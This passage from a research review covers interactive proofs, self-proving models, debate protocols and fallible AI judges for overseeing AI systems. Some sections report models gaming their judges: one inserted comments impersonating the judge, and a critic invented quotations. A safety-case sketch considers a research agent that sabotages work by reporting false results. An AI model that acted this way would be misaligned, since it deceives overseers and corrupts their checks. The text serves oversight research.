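Some tasks already have a verifier that people designed and proved sound. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, keep such a verifier fixed and train only the prover. A self-proving model answers a question and then convinces the verifier that its answer is right. Let F(x) be the correct answer to question x, and let μ be the distribution that users' questions come from. Two guarantees apply:

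- **Soundness.** For every question x, every wrong answer y ≠ F(x) and every prover, the verifier accepts y with probability at most s.
- **Verifiability.** For a question drawn from μ, the model produces an answer and gets it accepted with probability at least 1 − ε.

The verifier's soundness holds against any model, including one trained to deceive. Verifiability is a property of the model, a form of completeness that holds only on average. The model may fail every time on certain questions, as long as those questions are rare under μ, whereas the honest prover in a classical interactive proof must succeed on every true claim.

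In the university lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the researchers, asks students to show that the two guarantees imply accuracy. The verifier accepts the model's answer with probability at least 1 − ε and accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, so the model is right with probability at least 1 − ε − s. The converse fails because a very accurate model may be unable to prove anything.

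Amit and colleagues tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. In the experiment's code, *self proving models*, the proof consists of two further whole numbers, known as Bézout coefficients. For 84 and 30, the model should answer 6 and could give the coefficients −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

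Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that answered 3 would pass the first check, since 3 divides both numbers, but it could not pass the second, because every sum of this form is a multiple of 6. The soundness error is therefore zero.

The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 6.3 million parameters. Its inputs were pairs of numbers up to 10,000. The researchers compared three ways of teaching it to prove its answers. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of an honest prover convincing the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it attempts its own proofs, and training reinforces those the verifier accepts. This method needs no honest prover to imitate, but the model learns nothing until some attempts succeed. The researchers applied it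 after transcript learning. The third method adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the transcripts.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct and proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

At these rates, the model trained on plain transcripts would answer 9,880 of 10,000 questions correctly but prove only 6,030 of its answers. The verifier would reject 3,850 correct answers along with the 120 wrong ones. It would reject only 260 correct answers from the model trained on transcripts with intermediate steps, and it would accept no wrong answers from either model.

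Amit and colleagues also proved that transcript learning converges. The number of transcripts needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the failure rate, so halving the failure rate takes four times as many. The theorem assumes a training objective with no misleading local peaks, an assumption that rarely holds for neural networks. A more basic limit of the experiment is that its verifier did not need a prover, because Euclid's algorithm finds greatest common divisors quickly. The results show that a model can learn to produce proofs, but only for a task whose proofs are short, single messages.

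### More rounds, more provers

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, returned to learned verifiers. Their motivating example is a program that has to do what a description in ordinary language asks. They assume that nobody can practically turn the description into a formal specification, so the verifier has to learn what counts as correct. They showed that the link between equilibria and proof systems in the 2021 game depends on restricting the players' strategies, and that it can fail without those restrictions. They then compared that game with other protocols, including several new ones:

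| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Number of rounds | Problems covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 game | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | flexible | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | 1 | 1 | flexible | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | 2 | 1 | flexible | NEXP |

The last two protocols are new, and they also have zero-knowledge versions that use three verifiers and cover the same classes. The final column lists what each protocol can achieve with ideal players, and trained networks may achieve much less.

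The new single-prover protocol also changes the verifier's training objective. Training normally minimises the average error, but a verifier that a prover can always fool on one input in 10,000 has an average error of only 0.01% and a soundness error of 1. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore train the verifier to minimise the sum of its worst error on any true claim and its worst error on any false one. They proved that, with this objective, the approximate equilibria in which the verifier leads are exactly the valid proof systems.

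Nobody can measure worst-case performance over all inputs from a finite set of examples. One remedy is to assume that the problem is regular enough for good average performance to imply good worst-case performance. Another is to train an extra network to search for inputs on which the verifier fails. Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on a toy graph isomorphism problem and on code validation with language models. In both tests, soundness depends on how close training came to an equilibrium, which they describe as far from straightforward to reach. The theorem therefore sets a goal for training but does not guarantee that any particular verifier has met it.

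### Ten language models as Merlin

By 2026, general-purpose language models could act as provers without special training. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof Generation*, introduced Merlin-Bench, a set of 100 cases. In each, an agent, meaning a language model that can write and run programs, has to convince a fixed verifier named Arthur. In 36 cases it submits a single witness. Another 24 use existing checkers: Lean, the program verifier Dafny, and DRAT, a format for proofs that no setting of the variables makes a formula true. The other 40 require a conversation and come from six families, most of them based on protocols from 1985 to 1990:

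| Family | What the agent has to show | Bound on soundness error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph non-isomorphism | Two graphs differ however one renumbers them | 2⁻²⁴ |
| Sum-check | The value of a sum over all settings of up to 400 variables | 2⁻⁵⁰ |
| Layered circuits | The output of an arithmetic circuit | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
| Image size | A circuit has many different possible outputs | 2⁻²³ |
| Quantified formulas | A formula with alternating quantifiers is true | 2⁻⁴⁹ |
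| Hamiltonicity | A network has a round trip that visits every point once | 2⁻²⁴ |

Even the weakest bound, 2⁻²³, is about one in 8.4 million. It comes from a version of the set lower bound protocol, in which Arthur sends 128 random hash functions and the agent has to find a matching circuit output for at least 64. For a true claim, a match exists for each function with probability at least 80%, and for a false one with probability at most 25%. By Hoeffding's bound, a false claim reaches 64 matches with probability at most

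exp(−2 × 128 × 0.25²) = e⁻¹⁶,

which is just below 2⁻²³. This family rejects an honest prover with probability below one in ten billion, and the other five never do.

Every case has a true claim that an honest prover could get accepted, so the scores measure completeness in practice. An agent gets one attempt and ten minutes. Shu and colleagues tested ten models:

| Model | Interactive cases passed, out of 40 | All cases passed, out of 100 |
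| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 18 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 13 | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 9 | 32 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 8 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 22 |

The scores also depend on the software around the model and on how the cases were selected. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12 interactive cases with DeepSeek's own agent software but only 7 with OpenAI's Codex. The designers kept a case only if GPT-5.6-Sol could complete it when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed it without that help.

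Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Faults such as malformed messages or lost protocol state occurred in 7 of Sol's 16 failed interactive cases and 18 of Terra's 31. Advice about keeping records and leaving time to submit raised Terra's passes from 9 to 14. General hints about the mathematical method left Terra's passes at 9, while an explanation of how each instance was built and a strategy for solving it raised them to 22.

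Shu and colleagues also propose a test that relies on soundness, the property that a false claim almost never passes the checker. The evaluator would ask an agent to prove a claim in one session and its opposite in another, and give credit if exactly one proof succeeds. The evaluator does not need to know which claim is true, so the test could include open problems, such as whether a particular highly regular graph on 99 points exists.

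### What a weak or hostile model costs

With an exact verifier, the quality of the model affects only completeness. A weak or hostile model may fail to prove a true claim, but it cannot make a false claim pass with probability above the soundness bound. The same bounds apply to Kimi K3, which passed 3 interactive cases, and to Sol, which passed 24. A learned verifier does not give this guarantee. The one trained with a cooperative prover in 2021 accepted every true claim, but a hostile prover could fool it every time.

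The bound applies to each attempt. If a model could make a million independent attempts to prove one false claim, a soundness error of 2⁻²³ would give it up to about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. With an error of 2⁻⁵⁰, the chance would be below one in a billion, and for greatest common divisors it would remain zero. The bounds also assume that the agent never sees Arthur's secret or future coin flips. Merlin-Bench forbids agents from reading files outside their workspace and audits the record of each session.

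An exact verifier is possible when correctness has a formal definition and a sound test. This covers routes, timetables and factorisations that anyone can check directly, the output of a fully specified computation, and mathematical proofs written in Lean. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) also mentions Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. To check whether AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, while computing AB the standard way takes a billion. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, so 20 repetitions bring that probability below one in a million.

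No exact checker exists to decide whether a contract clause is fair or whether a program does what an informal description asks. People can sometimes write a formal version of part of the question and have the model prove that. But as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it came from, so a model could give a valid proof of the wrong statement.

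## Checkers that make mistakes, 2024 to 2026

When no exact checker exists, a person or another language model has to decide whether an answer is correct. Completeness and soundness are defined as before, but the probabilities now cover the verifier's mistakes as well as its coin flips. A tired reader who rejects correct answers lowers completeness. Soundness still has to hold against every prover, including one that has learned which mistakes the verifier tends to make.

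### Two checkers with the same error rate

Suppose a noisy checker gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, at random, whatever the question. If it judges the same answer 15 times, the majority verdict is wrong with probability about 0.003%. A biased checker that is always wrong on a fixed 10% of questions and right on the rest still has a 10% error rate after judging each answer 15 times.

A noisy checker that makes independent random errors and a biased checker that always errs on the same questions can both be right 90% of the time. But a prover that finds a question the biased checker gets wrong can get a false answer accepted every time. The biased checker may even look more reliable, because it never contradicts itself, while two verdicts by the noisy checker on the same question disagree 18% of the time. Detecting the bias requires testing the checker on questions with known answers.

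Groups of readers usually make both random errors and shared ones. If 60% of readers share a misconception about a question, a randomly chosen reader is right 40% of the time, but the majority vote of 231 such readers is right only about 0.1% of the time. Asking more readers removes the random error but leaves the shared one. The stochastic oracle in the 2023 debate protocol models only the random error.

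People who check AI answers make shared mistakes. For *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer two-choice questions outside their expertise with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

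Someone who agreed with GPT-4 every time would have been right on 75% of these questions. As a verifier, that person would have c = s = 1, like one that accepts everything. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people assisted by a model had outperformed both the model and unassisted people. They suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its users can.

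### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute looked for a debate protocol that could tolerate systematic human errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones. It adds a rule to debate that lets Bob pick a set of questions making up at most ε of the distribution and replace the human answer to any of them with whatever he likes. With ideal debaters, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim survives every such replacement, so human errors within ε cannot be the reason she wins.

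Bob's set is far too large to write down, so the verifier asks a saved copy of Bob which questions it rejects, as in cross-examination. The verifier also tests the copy on random questions to check that it does not reject too many.

The result depends on which distribution of questions the 1% or 5% refers to. Suppose people answer 99% of everyday questions correctly. Trained debaters might steer every dispute towards an odd kind of question that makes up only 0.5% of everyday questions, and people could get every question of that kind wrong. One could instead measure errors on the questions that debates produce, but those questions may have no known answers to compare with. A reply to the post suggests comparing people's answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time.

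A comment on the post raises another difficulty. The questions relevant to a dispute about one computer program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so if Bob chooses his set after hearing the claim, he can replace every relevant answer. Alice can then win only if she can prove the claim without human help.

### A person questioning a fixed model

Zhang and colleagues take a person's mistakes as given and work out what a review can still guarantee. In their September 2026 model, a person questions an AI model about one fixed claim, one check at a time. Three numbers describe each check:

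- **q** is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- **c** is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly.
- **a** is the lowest probability that an honest model gives an adequate reply.

In the worst case, a botched check always passes. A false claim therefore passes a check, as the person really performs it, with probability at most

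q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and reject it if a check fails or the allotted rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues proved that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model does. If the three numbers are the same in every round and K passed checks reach the threshold, the person accepts a true claim from an honest model with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Neither result assumes independent rounds, because the bounds for each round must hold whatever happened earlier.

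More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose Freivalds' test of a matrix product is used with q = 1/2, a = 0.99 and c about 0.991, and the goal is to accept false claims at most 5% of the time and true claims at least 90% of the time. Five checks meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. Four checks are too few, because even a person who makes no mistakes would accept a wrong product with probability up to 6.25%. A sixth check would lower the bound for true claims to 89.4%, below the target.

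Multiplying the matrices directly would be an exact check if the person made no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume that, with the same total effort, the person multiplies them correctly 93.8% of the time, so the probability of accepting a false claim is at most 6.2%. Splitting the work into small checks helps in this example, but that result depends on the assumed reliabilities. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as they assume, it would also meet both targets.

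For some claims, no number of checks is enough. Suppose a model outputs the claim that a conference schedule meets all of 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time, with c = 0.9. If only one requirement fails, a check finds it with probability as low as 0.009, so reaching δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks, more than the 100 needed to check every requirement once. The guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim is then below 10⁻¹⁵.

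The model accounts for systematic error through c, a bound that must hold for every question and every reply. If the organiser always misreads one type of entry, c is zero for that check, however well the organiser does on average. Zhang and colleagues warn that an average success rate is not evidence for such a bound. Nobody has yet measured these bounds in people.

### Learning what a judge accepts

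The classical theorems about debate assume that the debaters already know how to win. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out training, since a winning strategy may exist even if no model can find it.

Lechner and colleagues also criticise PSPACE as a yardstick. If ordinary or quantum computers can efficiently simulate any physical machine, as is widely believed, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone those of PSPACE. When an AI seems to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does with protein structure prediction, they think it has probably learned patterns in the cases that occur in nature. This criticism applies more to the 2018 theorem, which assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, than to the doubly efficient protocol of 2023.

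Lechner and colleagues therefore treat debate as a learning problem. Questions arrive one at a time. One debater proposes an answer, the two exchange arguments, and a judge gives a verdict. The debaters know which judges are possible but not which one they face, and they never see the right answers. The measure of success is how many proposed answers are wrong. If the debaters cooperate and use no randomness, the smallest number of mistakes they can guarantee is d, which Lechner and colleagues call the debate learning dimension.

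In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the proposer has two possible arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the right answer whatever the responder says. Otherwise, the judge gives whichever answer the responder names. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and tries another combination only after it loses. If the responder always names the opposite answer, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

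But suppose the responder is trained only to minimise its worst-case losses. It loses every round against a correct answer with a decisive argument, so by this measure all its strategies are equally good, including agreeing with everything. If it agrees with everything, the proposer has a 1/4 chance of starting with a wrong answer and the indecisive argument, and then wins every round, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses that the responder could have avoided.

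Even with this change, they found a set of judges for which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once. This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that cooperating debaters both try to reach the right answer, which overseers cannot take for granted.

A few wrong verdicts can also cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the learner. Lechner and colleagues proved that for some sets of judges, k misjudged rounds force a number of mistakes proportional to k·d. If d is 10 and the judge errs in 100 of 10,000 rounds, that means about 1,000 mistakes, ignoring constants, so a judge that is wrong 1% of the time can produce a learner that is wrong 10% of the time. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, 100 wrong labels lead to about 100 mistakes plus a smaller term.

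### How often model judges accept wrong answers

Some experimenters have measured the acceptance rates directly. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used a prover-verifier game to train models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. Zhang and colleagues report that people working under time limits also found the solutions easier to check.

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) tests a similar exchange without any training. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five sub-claims. A second model accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim that seems weakest. The exchange can last up to 12 turns. The system treats an answer as reliable if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues used the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice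 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects.

Zhang and colleagues later sorted such runs by whether the first answer was right. The shares of false and true answers accepted unchanged are the closest measured counterparts of s and c:

| Prover and verifier | Test | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
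| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |

On the harder test, the answers Haiku accepted were right about seven percentage points less often than those it didn't accept, though the margin of error just includes zero. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenges claims it partly understands and accepts those it cannot evaluate. The stronger pair still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but 41% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

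These rates are averages over questions, but soundness depends on the false claim that the checker is most likely to accept. A rate of 15% could mean that Haiku accepts each false answer 15% of the time, or that it always accepts the same seven and rejects the rest. Repeating the exchange would help only in the first case, and one run per question isn't enough to tell which is true.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong option on each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6%). It accepted 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it had to keep its defence convincing. Both rates are below the 15% for Sonnet's own mistakes. One likely reason is that those mistakes fall on questions that are also hard for Haiku, while the deliberate ones are spread over the whole test. Two fixed instructions are a much weaker test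 than a prover trained against the verifier.

A simpler method did about as well at picking reliable answers. Sedoc and colleagues report runs with different figures for the Claude pair. In those runs, a stricter version of the exchange accepted 65% of Sonnet's answers, and 89.9% of those were right. When they instead asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, they kept 72%, and 91.5% of those were right. The two methods missed different errors, and among the 107 questions that passed both, 96.3% of the answers were right.

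### When a critic helps a weak judge

Developers often train a model by rewarding the answers that a judge marks as correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests whether adding a critic makes the judge more accurate. A strong model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges the solution. The comparison condition has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all with known answers.

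They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution for itself:

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
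| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims. In these pairings, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With so few pairings, other differences between the models could explain the pattern. The result for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

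Rebuttals made almost no difference. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time.

### Training against a judge

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers may fail once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a fixed judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure progress.

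In the baseline, Alice writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether it is correct, and her reward is the share of votes in favor. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique before the judge votes. Bob's reward is one minus Alice's.

Without Bob, Alice's accuracy rose and then fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Taking eight votes reduces the effect of the judge's random errors, but it does not protect against a trick that works on all eight.

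With Bob, the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when an exact answer checker supplied the rewards. The stability may be more valuable than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

This result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues conclude that exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit also keeps Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

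Bob did not become honest even with the limit. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to quibble over the wording of problems because his reward depended on Alice losing. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Giving Alice a rebuttal made this weaker judge more reliable, although it had not helped the standard judge. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict, and he learned to do so only slowly. Alice's accuracy therefore improved in a game where neither player argued as the theory of honest debate describes.

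### What a theorem adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, sends back a paper, and is then reset. Its developers have trained it through debate to give correct answers. The safety case has four main claims: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, playing well means being right most of the time, the error rate stays low during use, and a few errors cannot cause a disaster.

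A soundness theorem can support only part of this argument. It can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as an ideal procedure, one that explores every argument and counterargument and asks people to judge each line. Nobody can run that procedure, and the theorem does not establish that its answers are true. The sketch proposes different support for each premise:

| Premise | Support proposed in 2025 |
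| --- | --- |
| Models with realistic computing power can play the game well | Proof |
| Debate nearly matches the ideal procedure | Proof |
| Training has found such players | Training measurements, and methods that do not exist yet |
| People's systematic errors are small enough | Trial debates, and comparison with known answers |
| The model that stands in for human judges imitates them faithfully | Tests of its ability to deceive |
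| Small errors do not change the ideal procedure's answer | None yet |
| The error rate stays low during use | Continued training |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | Analysis of how the agent could do harm |

The corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate now supports the two premises marked "proof", but only for stable arguments that split into a few sub-claims at a time. We still lack methods to show that the agent is not deliberately avoiding some strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts. They assume that random errors cancel out over training and worry only about systematic ones. In the 2026 training experiment, a model quickly found such systematic errors in the judge.

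The last two premises connect the error rate to harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session, its error rate is at most 0.1%, and sabotage would take 100 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is then at most 10. If errors were independent, the chance of reaching 100 would be negligible. But an agent that plans its sabotage could make its errors together, and without independence the expected number only guarantees that the chance is at most 10/100, or 10%. The sketch therefore also relies on isolating and resetting the agent, so that bad actions cannot build up across sessions. It does not cover uses in which a single error could be catastrophic.

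Researchers have also criticised the wider approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after its development, while engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

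A post with the same title, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share a flaw. Suppose ten findings each favour safety by odds of four to one. If they are independent, the combined odds are 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. If all ten rest on the same untested assumption, the combined odds may be no better than four to one. A judge who checks each finding separately will not be able to tell which case applies.
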